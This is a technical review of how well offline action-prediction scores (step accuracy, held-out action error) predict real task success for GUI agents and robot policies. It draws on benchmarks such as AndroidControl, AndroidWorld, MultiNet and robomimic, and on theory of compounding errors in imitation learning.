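For robots, the usual offline score is held-out action error, the average distance between predicted and demonstrated actions on demonstrations not used in training. Researchers average either the absolute differences or their squares, as in the regression losses, and the choice can change which policy scores better.

Suppose two policies are scored on a 17-second recording at 30 frames a second, with six numbers per frame, each on a scale from −1 to 1. One is perfect except that it closes the gripper half a second late, after the arm has begun to lift. The other is wrong by 0.01 on every number, which would be hard to see.

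| Policy | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the gripper late | 0.0098 | 0.0196 |
| Slightly off throughout | 0.0100 | 0.0001 |

The policy that probably misses the object has the lower absolute error. Squared error ranks the two policies correctly here, but it also gave a better score to the policy that drove into the obstacle.

*An Open-Source Software Toolkit & Benchmark Suite for the Evaluation and Adaptation* (Guruprasad, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MultiNet to test general models on recorded actions from many sources. Its control data includes more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot, Atari games, and Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels. The models tested include VLAs and ordinary vision-language models, which receive a description of the task, the available actions and the required output format.

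MultiNet measures squared error on continuous actions. For choices among a fixed set of actions, it uses measures such as F1, which combines the share of predicted actions that are correct with the share of recorded actions that the model predicts. It also uses Brier mean absolute error, which compares the model's probabilities with a target of 1 for the recorded action and 0 for the others. A model that gives the recorded button a probability of 0.4 therefore gets some credit even if it gives another button a higher probability. MultiNet counts invalid outputs separately, so that an answer in the wrong format isn't mistaken for a bad choice of action.

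Guruprasad and colleagues report that the models consistently failed to generalise to unfamiliar robots and games. Some of this failure may come from how they adapted the models. Procgen numbers its actions, whereas the robot model π0 outputs 32 real numbers. They took the first of these, rescaled it and rounded it to the nearest whole number to get a game action. If the right action is 5, a rescaled output of 4.4 rounds to 4, which could be a completely different move because the numbering is arbitrary. A low score on Procgen is good evidence that a robot policy, as it stands, can't play the game, but weaker evidence about how well it can interpret the game.

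### How the answer format changes a score

Navigation models often choose from a short list of actions. In *PGN*, Xian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow instructions such as "walk past the kitchen and stop near the vase". The model has four actions: move forward 25 centimetres, turn left 15 degrees, turn right 15 degrees, and stop. They tested successive versions on 500 held-out recordings, always giving the model the expert's earlier observations as input.

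Exact-string match counts a response as correct only if it is identical to the standard wording of the expert's action. Normalised match first extracts the action from the response, so extra words don't matter. The last column below is the normalised match divided by the share of responses that weren't empty. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Not empty | Exact match | Normalised match | Normalised match, when not empty |
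|---|---|---|---|---|
| V5 | 33.98 | 25.40 | 25.40 | 75 |
| V6 | 99.17 | 11.61 | 23.18 | 23 |
| V9 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 62.29 | 62 |

V6's score doubles, from 11.61% to 23.18%, although the model's choices are the same. V9 writes out its reasoning before the action, so its output can never match the expert's exactly, even though its actions match the expert's most often.

Normalising doesn't correct for empty responses. V5 and V6 have similar normalised scores, but V5 was right on three quarters of the frames it answered, perhaps because it answered only the easier ones. V6 answered nearly every frame and did slightly worse than picking one of the four actions at random, which would be right 25% of the time.

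Even 62% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the expert moved forward. The recordings average 80 predictions each. If 60 of those were "forward", a model that always answered "forward" would score 75% and never turn or stop. Xian and colleagues say their scores don't measure whether the model reaches its destination.

Multiple-choice questions avoid most format problems. *BEAR* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a set on predicting the next action from images or video. For instance, if someone has just picked up a cup to rinse it, the next step is to approach the tap. The wrong options are similar in meaning to the right one, and some questions include "none of the above". Random guessing scores 25%. GPT-5, the best of the 20 models overall, scored 61%, and human volunteers scored 92% on a smaller sample.

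When the options are fixed, question writers can leave out other reasonable actions. But the model only has to recognise a good next step, not come up with one or specify where to click or how to move an arm. Qi and colleagues also found that many wrong answers came from misreading what was happening, such as not recognising that someone was stirring, so the test measures perception as much as planning.

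### When another action is also right

Yang and colleagues call offline rewards "partially verifiable". Let $A^*(s)$ be the set of actions that would correctly advance the task in situation $s$, and let $\tilde r(s,a)$ be 1 if action $a$ matches the recorded one and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\tilde r(s,a)=1 \;\Rightarrow\; a\in A^*(s) \qquad\text{but}\qquad \tilde r(s,a)=0 \;\not\Rightarrow\; a\notin A^*(s)$$

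A match shows that the action was valid, but a mismatch leaves the question open. The probability that a policy $\pi$ does something valid is the probability it gives to the recorded action, $\tilde a$, plus the probability it gives to all other valid actions, $\eta$:

$$\pi(A^*(s)\mid s)=\pi(\tilde a\mid s)+\eta_\pi(s)$$

Offline scores include only the first term. Suppose that at the fourth step of the grocery task, a policy assigns a probability of 0.6 to the "Add" button, 0.3 to the product page and 0.1 to an advert. The first two actions are valid, so the policy does something valid 90% of the time, but its expected score is 0.6. If further training swapped the first two probabilities, its expected score would fall to 0.3, although it would still do something valid 90% of the time.

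*BacktrackAgent* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how much this matters. The dataset it uses, Mobile3M, stores the pages that different actions lead to, so the researchers could carry out a model's own choices and check whether the model reached the final page of the recording.

| Model | Every action matched | Reached the final page |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, fine-tuned | 27.5% | 44.8% |
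| BacktrackAgent | 33.5% | 54.1% |

BacktrackAgent checks the result of each action and can go back and try again, so some of its extra successes may come from correcting mistakes. Qwen2-VL has no such mechanism, but its gap is still 17 points. Requiring every action to match would have failed more than a third of the attempts that reached the right page. Checking the final page is also an imperfect test, since an agent ordering coffee might reach the checkout with the wrong cup size.

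Most datasets don't allow this check. Auto-UI, for example, is a benchmark of recorded tasks without these stored pages, so Wu and colleagues could only compare BacktrackAgent's actions with the recorded ones. The agent matched 78.0% of the steps and 29.7% of the complete tasks, but the recordings don't show how many of its attempts at the other 70% of tasks would have worked.

### When the recorded action is wrong

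Yang and colleagues' first implication holds only if the recorded action is valid. They estimate that roughly 20% of AndroidControl's steps have errors in the action type or the coordinates. *AndroidControl-Curated* (2025) found labels that contradict what is on the screen, instructions too vague to follow, and steps with several valid actions.

If a fifth of the labels were wrong, an agent that always acted correctly would score about 80%, but UI-TARS-72B scored 95.1% on AndroidControl's low-level steps. Qu and colleagues' rules may keep some of the errors from counting, for example by leaving out the steps that open an app. A model could also learn the errors from its training data. If the recording software regularly stored taps slightly off target, or gave a certain gesture the wrong type, a model trained on similar recordings could learn to do the same and score higher than one that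 acted correctly.

Label errors lower the score of a general model that has never seen the dataset more than that of a model trained on its conventions. This is another reason not to read much into a comparison between UI-TARS-72B and GPT-5.6.

### Repairing the answer key

Yang and colleagues corrected the labels in AndroidControl and in the multimodal version of Mind2Web, where they also rewrote the history of past actions in ordinary language. Their AndroidControl-v2 test has only 398 steps, so their agent's score of 64.3% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Its lead over GPT-5, which scored 61.3% with a separate model to locate elements, could be due to chance.

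Checking labels by hand is slow, but checking them with a model can discard correct ones. To clean their training data, Yang and colleagues had an existing model predict each action ten times and dropped the step if fewer than three predictions matched the label. A second model checked that the recorded click was on the right element. The two filters reduced 170,000 steps to 81,000. Some of the discarded steps were surely correct but difficult. Losing them may be acceptable in training, but cleaning a test set this way would make it easier and favour models that resemble the one doing the checking.

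*AndroidControl-Curated* corrects wrong labels, clarifies instructions, accepts several actions where more than one is valid, and checks clicks against a box instead of a point. These corrections can show that developers underestimated an agent, but the agent still makes the same mistakes on a real phone. The paper therefore goes too far when it concludes that the benchmark's quality, and not the models, was the main thing preventing practical use of agents that run on a phone.

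Yang and colleagues also give each model four attempts and report how often at least one is correct. By this measure, Qwen2.5-VL-72B rises from 56.5% to 72.9% and overtakes their best agent, which rises from 64.3% to 70.6%. The score doesn't show whether the larger model was dividing its probability between several valid actions or just benefited more from extra guesses.

Partial credit has a similar limitation. Qu and colleagues' training reward gives one point for the right type of action and another for the right details. In the grocery task, opening the product page would earn one point for being a click, but so would clicking an advert. They also tried a click reward that decreases gradually with distance from the target, and it worked about as well as the all-or-nothing version. Both schemes reward closeness to the recorded action, so they don't help an agent that takes a different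 route.

*ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows for alternative routes through a task. The researchers collected 249 phone tasks from older people in China. For 119 of these, annotators recorded several ways of doing each task, and the researchers merged matching screens to form a graph. Each screen is a node, and each recorded action is a link from one screen to the next. The agent passes if it follows these links to the end of the task and then declares that it has finished. Clicks can be up to 50 pixels off, and typed text doesn't have to match exactly.

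This fix works best for the grocery example, because one annotator could go through the product page and another could use the button in the list. The agent's choice would then determine which screen it received next.

The best agent still completed only 31.1% of the graph tasks. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 16.0% of them, compared with 76.2% of the 130 tasks that Zhan and colleagues ran on live apps. The two sets contain different tasks and apps, so the gap can't be attributed to the graphs alone. But Zhan and colleagues suggest that part of it comes from requiring every action to follow a recorded link, while an agent on a live app can take another route or recover from a mistake.

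More annotators would add more links to the graph of their routes, but an agent that opens a page none of them visited would still fail, whether the page was a dead end or a shortcut. Even if the graph included every route the annotators took and the labels were perfect, the score would measure only agreement with a demonstrator in situations that a demonstrator reached.

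## From correct steps to finished tasks

An agent with 95% step accuracy sounds close to reliable, but a 20-step task gives it 20 chances to go wrong. If it has to get every step right, and is equally likely to slip at each one, its chance of finishing is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

An agent would need a step accuracy of about 99.5% to finish 90% of 20-step tasks, assuming that errors are independent, that it never recovers from one, and that each step has only one valid action. This is the simplest argument that a good next-action score doesn't guarantee finished tasks. Relaxing the assumptions can greatly raise or lower the estimate.

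### One hundred errors, spread differently

Suppose a test has 100 recordings of 20 steps each, and an agent gets 100 of the 2,000 steps wrong. Its step accuracy is 95% wherever the errors fall, but the number of recordings it matches from start to finish isn't fixed:

| Where the 100 errors fall | Recordings matched throughout |
|---|---|
| One in each recording | 0 |
| At random | About 36 |
| All in the same five recordings | 95 |

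Real errors probably cluster to some extent, since an agent that misreads an app on one screen is likely to misread it on the next. Clustering makes the 36% too pessimistic.

Recovery has a similar effect. If the agent notices and undoes half its mistakes, only 2.5% of steps leave an uncorrected mistake, and its chance of finishing rises to 60% (ignoring the extra steps needed to undo them). If half of the remaining actions counted as mistakes were valid ones that the demonstrator didn't take, the chance rises to 78%.

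But the 95% was measured on screens that a demonstrator reached. An agent that opens the wrong page may see a screen that appears in no recording, where its accuracy could be far below 95%. In that case, even 36% is too high an estimate.

### When one mistake leads to more

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyses the worst case for compounding errors. Suppose a policy is wrong in 1% of the situations that an expert meets, and its first mistake leads somewhere so unfamiliar that every later action is wrong too. Over 20 steps, a mistake on the first step then results in 20 wrong actions, while a mistake on the last step results in one.

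Let $\epsilon$ be the error rate on the expert's situations and $T$ the number of steps. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most $\epsilon$, and it leads to at most $T$ wrong actions. Adding this up over $T$ steps gives

$$\text{expected wrong actions} \le T^2\epsilon$$

With a 1% error rate, the worst case compares with independent errors as follows:

| Steps in the task | Expected wrong actions, independent errors | Expected wrong actions, every action wrong after the first mistake |
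|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 7.2 |
| 80 | 0.8 | 25.3 |

Doubling the task's length doubles the number of wrong actions if errors are independent, but multiplies it by about 3.6 in the worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that this worst-case bound is tight, because in some problems the number of errors grows quadratically with the task's length.

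The $T^2$ factor applies to the number of wrong actions, or to any penalty that adds up over the steps. If it only matters whether the alarm is set at the end, an attempt can fail only once, and the chance of making any mistake is at most $T\epsilon$. For a 20-step task, this bound is 20% with a 1% error rate and 100% with a 5% error rate. A bound of 100% guarantees nothing, and it matches the case above in which every recording contains one error.

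### Asking the expert about the policy's own mistakes

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help, because a competent expert rarely gets into trouble and so rarely shows how to get out of it. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the missing examples:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
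3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeat.

The policy chooses where to go, but the expert supplies the correct action. Pomerleau's shifted camera images had a similar purpose, though he had to guess which situations the van would get into.

Ross and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

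$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost of a task, $\pi^*$ is the expert, $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy, and $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best available policy on the situations visited during training. The last term doesn't grow with the length of the task. The quantity $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, as after opening the wrong tab, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If the action can't be undone, like sending a half-written email, and it ruins everything that follows, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the extra cost can again grow with the square of $T$.

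They tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A simple linear model steered from a small image of the screen, and a human player gave the correct steering. When the model learned only from the player's own laps, extra laps didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of training and never fell off after 15.

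In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the state of the game. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy trained on its play had no examples of standing right against one and often got stuck there. Under DAgger, the policy reached the same spots during training, the program labelled them with the actions it would take, and later versions learned to get free.

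DAgger's drawback is the expert time it requires. For a phone agent, a person would have to look through the screens that each new version of the agent reached and give an action for every one. Ortega and colleagues also recommend this kind of training when the expert knows something that the recordings don't show, so it can address two separate problems at once. But most of the datasets described so far are fixed recordings, which can't provide expert actions for new screens.

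### Why longer tasks needn't need more demonstrations

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that much of the quadratic penalty for behaviour cloning comes from analysing the policy one step at a time. For years, the quadratic bound had seemed to show that behaviour cloning was a poor choice for long tasks.

Another way to limit the policy's possible loss is to consider the whole attempt rather than each step. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given situation. Until the policy first acts differently, it goes through exactly the same situations as the expert. So the chance that a rollout ever departs from what the expert would do equals the chance that the policy would disagree with the expert somewhere in a recording. After departing, the policy can lose at most the total reward for the task, $R$, whereas the step-by-step argument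 adds up a possible loss for every step.

The training loss matters too. The log loss, which is the same cross-entropy used for text, is lowest for the policy that makes the complete recordings most probable. With $n$ demonstrations, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected reward of the resulting policy falls short of the expert's by at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies that the training could have produced. The length of the task appears nowhere. If the logarithm is 10 and finishing the task is worth 1, then 800 demonstrations guarantee a success rate within 10 percentage points of the expert's, whether the task takes 20 steps or 200.

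This is consistent with the arithmetic at the start of the section. The theorem is about how many demonstrations a policy needs, and it doesn't change the arithmetic for a policy already known to have 95% step accuracy. Longer recordings contain more examples of what the expert does, so under the theorem's conditions the error per step falls as tasks get longer. A 10% chance of disagreeing with the expert at least once in a task means an error rate of about 0.5% per step over 20 steps, and about 0.05% over 200.

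However, the conditions are demanding. The total reward can't grow with the length of the task, and the policy has to use the same network at every step, one that can represent the expert's policy. If the best available policy still disagrees with the expert at some steps, the length of the task can multiply that error again. Experts who vary their actions are also harder to learn from, and if rewards accumulate at every step, the number of demonstrations needed to learn from them can still grow with the square of the task's length.

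Foster and colleagues trained policies to imitate a simulated walking figure and a player of the Atari game Beamrider. As the tasks got longer, the policies' performance relative to the expert stayed the same or improved slightly. Each expert was a neural network with the same architecture as its imitator, so one of the theorem's main conditions held by design. In a third task, closing a sequence of brackets in the right order, the imitator did worse as the sequences got longer. The researchers attribute this to the expert's rule becoming more complex with length.

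GUI recordings come from many people, some of whom know things the screen doesn't show, so a model that receives only the screen probably can't represent the "expert" exactly. For these agents, the result is evidence that behaviour cloning isn't hopeless on long tasks, but it is weaker evidence that task length makes no difference.

### Small errors in continuous movement

A policy can match an expert's button presses exactly for hundreds of steps, but a robot's predicted joint positions are nearly always slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that these small errors can hurt performance over a whole task much more than errors in discrete actions do. The guarantees for discrete actions require a policy to match the expert's actions exactly most of the time, or to match their probabilities closely.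 Neither is feasible when actions are continuous and the expert has one precise action in each situation.

The paper's main theorem shows that a learned policy's error in use can grow exponentially with the number of steps, compared with the error achievable on the expert's own data, even when the physical system is stable. Stable means that the effect of a small push dies away quickly, and here this holds both with and without the expert in control. The theorem proves this growth for some such systems when the expert and the learned policy both act smoothly and without randomness. For example, an error of 0.001 that grows by 20% at each step exceeds 9 after 50 steps.

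The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations don't contain enough information for the learner to tell which system is the real one. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would fail to imitate either expert. Any smooth policy that imitates well enough therefore destabilises one of the two systems, and small errors then compound.

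The researchers built such a system and simulated several policies on it. A network trained on squared error drifted badly. Diffusion Policy did better, especially when it executed chunks of four or eight actions without observing the new state in between. Sending random commands, or none at all, produced larger errors at first, but these didn't accumulate, and over time both approaches had smaller errors than every learned policy.

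The earlier case for chunks and diffusion involved demonstrators who passed an obstacle on different sides. Here the more complex policies help even though the expert has only one way of doing the task. Varied demonstrations also help. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that ordinary behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert's data is spread widely enough around the usual path. But if the system is unstable to begin with, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out such growth.

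These are worst cases on systems designed to be hard. Foster and colleagues' walking figure also had continuous actions but showed no such explosion. The theorem shows that a tiny held-out action error doesn't guarantee a good rollout, but it can't be used to predict how often real robots have this problem.

### What has to hold for an offline score to count

None of these results deals with a problem peculiar to GUI scoring, in which a predicted action can be valid and still fail to match. Yang and colleagues derived a bound that includes it. If $J$ is now the probability of finishing the task,

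$$J \ge 1 - H \cdot C \cdot (1 - M - \eta)$$

$H$ is the maximum number of steps. $M$ is the offline match, the average probability the policy gives to the demonstrated action, and $\eta$ is the average probability it gives to valid actions that nobody demonstrated. $C$ measures how much the situations the policy visits differ from the recorded ones.

If every failed attempt contains at least one invalid action, the chance of failing is at most the sum of the chances of an invalid action at each of the $H$ steps. In recorded situations, the average chance of an invalid action is $1 - M - \eta$. By definition, the policy visits any situation at most $C$ times as often as the recordings do, so its own average chance of an invalid action is at most $C$ times that value.

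With 10 steps and an offline match of 0.6, the bound gives:

| $C$ | $\eta$ | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.20 | None (the formula gives −1) |
| 2 | 0.35 | None (the formula gives 0) |

The offline score is the same in every row. An evaluator who has only the recordings can measure $M$, but not $\eta$ or $C$.

Setting $C$ to 1 is also optimistic, because it is the best possible case. Yang and colleagues define $C$ by comparing the situations at a single step with the whole dataset. If a task has ten steps and each has its own screen, each screen makes up a tenth of the data. A policy that copies the demonstrator perfectly is certain to be on the first screen at step one, which is ten times that screen's share of the data, so $C$ is 10. The product $H \cdot C$ is then 100, which is again the square of the task length. If the policy can reach a screen that is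 in no recording, the bound doesn't apply.

The formula is of little use for calculating an agent's success rate, but it can help in deciding when to trust a comparison between agents. If two agents have similar values of $C$ and $\eta$, the one with the higher offline match has the better guarantee. If one takes more unrecorded routes or strays further from the screens the demonstrators saw, the offline ranking could be wrong.

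### The same models, scored both ways

Researchers can directly test whether offline scores agree with success on real tasks by measuring both for the same set of models. In *UI-S1*, Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared step accuracy on AndroidControl's high-level instructions with success on AndroidWorld's 116 phone tasks. They measured agreement by $R^2$, the share of the variation in AndroidWorld success that a straight-line fit to the offline score accounts for. It was 0.470 for offline scores on AndroidControl and 0.398 for those on GUI Odyssey.

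They also proposed a score called Semi-Online Performance. It uses AndroidControl's recordings, but the model's history contains its own earlier actions and reasoning, and the run stops at the first action that doesn't match the recording. The score is the average of the typical share of a recording that the model gets through before it stops and the share of recordings it matches completely. Its $R^2$ with AndroidWorld success was 0.934.

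The table gives percentages for seven of their models. The third column applies the arithmetic from the start of this section to AndroidControl's average task length of 5.5 steps. The bottom five rows show the same 7-billion-parameter model before and after different kinds of training.

| Model | Step accuracy | Predicted full matches | Actual full matches | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 72.5 | 17 | 14.0 | 33.0 |
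| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 69.2 | 13 | 10.6 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 52.7 | 3 | 9.1 | 14.9 |
| + fine-tuning on demonstrations | 56.1 | 4 | 9.3 | 21.7 |
| + offline reinforcement learning | 59.0 | 5 | 10.5 | 15.7 |
| + semi-online reinforcement learning | 66.8 | 11 | 16.0 | 30.4 |
| + fine-tuning, then semi-online (UI-S1-7B) | 68.2 | 12 | 16.3 | 34.0 |

AgentCPM-GUI-8B and UI-S1-7B have almost the same step accuracy, but UI-S1-7B finished twice as many AndroidWorld tasks. Offline reinforcement learning improved step accuracy more than fine-tuning did, but increased the number of finished tasks much less. The simple arithmetic gives a roughly correct completion rate for the stronger models and one that is far too low for the weaker ones. Clustered errors would explain part of this underestimate, as would the mix of task lengths, since even a weak model can match a two-step recording.

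Semi-online reinforcement learning applies the same idea to training. The model works through a recorded demonstration with its own outputs in the history, and when an action doesn't match the demonstrator's, the software can substitute the demonstrator's action and continue. Offline reinforcement learning on the same data gives the model the demonstrator's history at every step. On AndroidWorld, the semi-online version scored 30.4% and the offline version 15.7%, which suggests that training with its own history helps a model. The semi-online version also gives credit for later steps, however, and this may explain part of the difference.

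The gap between 0.470 and 0.934 probably overstates the new score's advantage. Calculating $R^2$ from the nine models for which Lu and colleagues report all the necessary results gives about 0.50 for step accuracy and 0.71 for Semi-Online Performance, and five of the nine are versions of one base model. AndroidWorld results are also sensitive to details. Lu and colleagues list Qwen2.5VL-7B twice, at 22.0% and, with their own prompt, at 14.9%, a difference large enough to move it from ahead of AgentCPM-GUI-8B to behind it.

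The new score also doesn't fix the problem of valid detours, because a sensible action that the demonstrator didn't take still ends the run. Every earlier action therefore matches the recording, so the model's "own" history differs from the demonstrator's mainly in the reasoning text, and the model never has to deal with the consequences of a mistake.

### Does the link survive training?

Yang and colleagues looked at checkpoints from the reinforcement-learning stage of their 3- and 7-billion-parameter agents, which rewards them for matching the recorded action. Some runs included a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. According to their theory, the penalty should limit $C$ and $\eta$ and so preserve the link between offline and online scores.

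The rank correlation between AndroidControl and AndroidWorld scores was 0.83 with the penalty and 0.53 without it. The training rewards were almost the same in both cases. Without the penalty, the reward kept rising even as performance on both benchmarks fell and the policy's choices became much less varied.

The difference between the two correlations, 0.83 and 0.53, could easily have arisen by chance, because the p-values that Yang and colleagues report imply only about 14 checkpoints in each group. Checkpoints from one training run also resemble each other, so the effective sample size is even smaller.

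Their main results give step accuracy on the corrected AndroidControl test and an AndroidWorld success rate for 17 systems, from a 3-billion-parameter model up to GPT-5. Across these systems, $R^2$ between the two measures works out at about 0.70. This is considerably higher than the 0.470 in *UI-S1*, perhaps because the labels are cleaner or the systems differ more widely in ability. An offline score separates weak agents from strong ones fairly well, but it is much less reliable for choosing between two agents with similar scores, which is often what a developer wants to do.

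The correlations between checkpoints, and nearly all the figures in *UI-S1*, come from small open models. Neither study includes the commercial models of late 2026, which may well recover from mistakes more often.

### Taking the reasoning away

Yang and colleagues compared their 3-billion-parameter agent with and without written reasoning, as mentioned earlier, and their results also show how much an offline test can miss. A third version was trained with the reasoning but acted without it. The first three columns show step accuracies and the last shows the share of tasks finished, all in per cent.

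| Reasoning | Mind2Web | AndroidControl, high-level | AndroidControl, low-level | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training and use | 42.7 | 55.8 | 89.5 | 25.2 |
| In training only | 42.5 | 52.0 | 88.2 | 18.3 |
| Neither | 43.4 | 48.7 | 85.2 | 12.2 |

Removing the reasoning would halve the number of tasks the agent finishes on AndroidWorld, from about 29 to 14. A developer who looked only at the Mind2Web results would conclude that the reasoning was useless and remove it to save time.

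The comparison isn't quite fair, because Mind2Web uses websites and AndroidWorld uses phone apps. AndroidControl is closer to AndroidWorld, and high-level step accuracy on it did fall, by 7 points. An offline test on similar tasks therefore detected part of the loss, but a 7-point drop wouldn't lead anyone to expect the success rate to halve.

The same pattern appeared before reinforcement learning. Without reasoning, the fine-tuned agent's score rose from 32.0% to 35.2% on Mind2Web but fell from 13.0% to 5.2% on AndroidWorld. This is probably because reasoning matters most when something unexpected happens, such as a pop-up or a click that has no effect, and recordings of competent people contain few such moments.

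### When the offline score is too low

All the examples so far concern agents that look better offline than they are, but offline tests can also underrate agents. Wu and colleagues' models reached the right final page much more often than they matched every recorded action. Another agent, which operates websites, scored 12% offline and 36% when run live.

Multiplying step accuracies makes this error worse. Yang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter agent matched 64.3% of high-level steps on the corrected AndroidControl test. Multiplying that accuracy across five steps gives a predicted completion rate of 11%, and longer tasks would give a lower one. Yet the agent finished 42.6% of AndroidWorld's tasks. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, but a gap that large is hard to explain unless many of the agent's mismatches were harmless or the agent corrected them.

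Step accuracy also underestimates some agents more than others. GPT-4o, paired with a separate model to locate elements on the screen, had almost the same step accuracy as Yang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter agent (57.0% against 57.3%). But on AndroidWorld, GPT-4o finished 42.6% of the tasks and the smaller agent finished 25.2%. The smaller agent had trained on recordings from AndroidControl and similar datasets, so it had learned how the people in them tend to carry out tasks. GPT-4o probably chose more valid actions that didn't match the recordings, or recovered better from its errors. Neither raises an offline score, so ranking agents by step accuracy tends to favour those trained to imitate the people in the test.

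## Whether prediction error tracks success on robots

Robot researchers have known since at least 2021 that choosing a policy by its prediction score can go badly wrong. In their robomimic study, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, saved each policy many times during training and gave every saved version, or checkpoint, 50 attempts at a simulated task. They could then check what happens if a developer picks a checkpoint without running any of them. One way is to pick the lowest validation loss, which is the training loss calculated on demonstrations kept out of training. Another is to take the last checkpoint. Either way, the success rate was 10% to 100% lower than the best checkpoint's. (Cowling cites this as 50% to 100% worse "on the robot", but the comparison was in simulation.)

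On two of the harder tasks, with 30% of the demonstrations held out, the success rates were:

| Task | Best checkpoint | Checkpoint with lowest validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Put a square nut on a rod | 80.7% | 2.7% |
| Pass a hammer from one arm to the other and put it in a bin | 64.0% | 0.7% |

The figures for the best checkpoint are slightly inflated, since each is the highest of about 40 noisy measurements, but noise can't explain a fall to almost zero. Validation loss was lowest early in training, and success often kept rising long afterwards, even as the loss rose.

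Developers use prediction scores to follow a single training run, to judge whether more demonstrations helped, to compare different kinds of model, and to choose between seeds, which are copies of a policy trained on the same data with different random numbers. A score that works for one of these purposes can fail for another.

### Four policies on one arm

Cowling's study of the ball-and-basket task compares offline scores with results on a real robot. It covers ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0.5, trained on 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 demonstrations, with each smaller set contained in the larger ones. Cowling also trained a second version of Diffusion Policy on recordings without the idle period before the operator moves. The study includes 82 checkpoints and 930 rollouts, and its offline scores come from 25 held-out demonstrations.

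The main score is held-out action error. Cowling runs the policy as it would run on the robot and averages the absolute difference between its actions and the demonstrator's over the steps the robot would execute before predicting again.

These are the success rates, in per cent, from 20 to 50 rollouts each:

| Policy | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 3 | 28 | 45 | 93 | 88 |
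| π0.5 | 40 | 70 | 68 | 75 | 73 |
| SmolVLA | 5 | 10 | 53 | 35 | 38 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed recordings | 0 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| Diffusion Policy, full recordings | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

### Comparing amounts of data

Held-out error fell by 31% to 40% as the number of demonstrations increased from 12 to 200, and success rates generally rose. Cowling used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely the two were related. The correlation is −1 if lower error always goes with a higher success rate, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

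Prediction error and success could correlate strongly just because both depend on the amount of training data. Cowling therefore simulated 5,000 sets of results in which all checkpoints of a policy trained on the same number of demonstrations had the same chance of success, so error gave no further information about success once the number of demonstrations was known.

| Policy | Measured correlation | Correlation expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Correlation among checkpoints with the same demonstrations |
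|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, full | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The measured correlations roughly match those the simulations predict. If a developer already knows that one ACT policy was trained on 25 demonstrations and another on 100, measuring their prediction errors barely helps predict which will do better.

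Error can also keep falling when success doesn't rise. The success rate of π0.5 stayed near 70% with more than 25 demonstrations, and SmolVLA did worse with 200 demonstrations than with 50. But Cowling trained each policy for a fixed number of steps, so more demonstrations meant fewer passes through each one. Training π0.5 took 31 passes through the data with 12 demonstrations and about two with 200. Longer training might have raised the success rates with more demonstrations, so the table doesn't show that extra demonstrations had stopped helping.

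### Choosing between seeds

The last column of the correlation table compares policies trained on the same demonstrations with different seeds. None of these correlations is distinguishable from zero.

This is partly because the rollouts are noisy. Cowling tested 12 pairs of runs in which the same checkpoint attempted the same ten ball placements twice, and the number of successes differed by two on average. Success rates across ACT's seeds varied no more than chance would explain. There may have been no real difference between the seeds, so the result is weak evidence about whether prediction error could identify a better ACT seed if one existed.

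SmolVLA's success rate did vary between seeds. With 200 demonstrations, the four seeds succeeded in 1, 3, 4 and 7 of their ten rollouts, and the arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10. Their held-out errors differed by only about 1%, so a developer choosing by error could easily have picked a seed with which the arm usually didn't move.

### Comparing model families

At 200 demonstrations, policies with higher error tended to succeed more often, with a correlation of +0.90 between error and success. The Diffusion Policy trained on full recordings had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts across all amounts of data. A developer who used held-out error to choose which policy to run on the robot would have picked the worst one.

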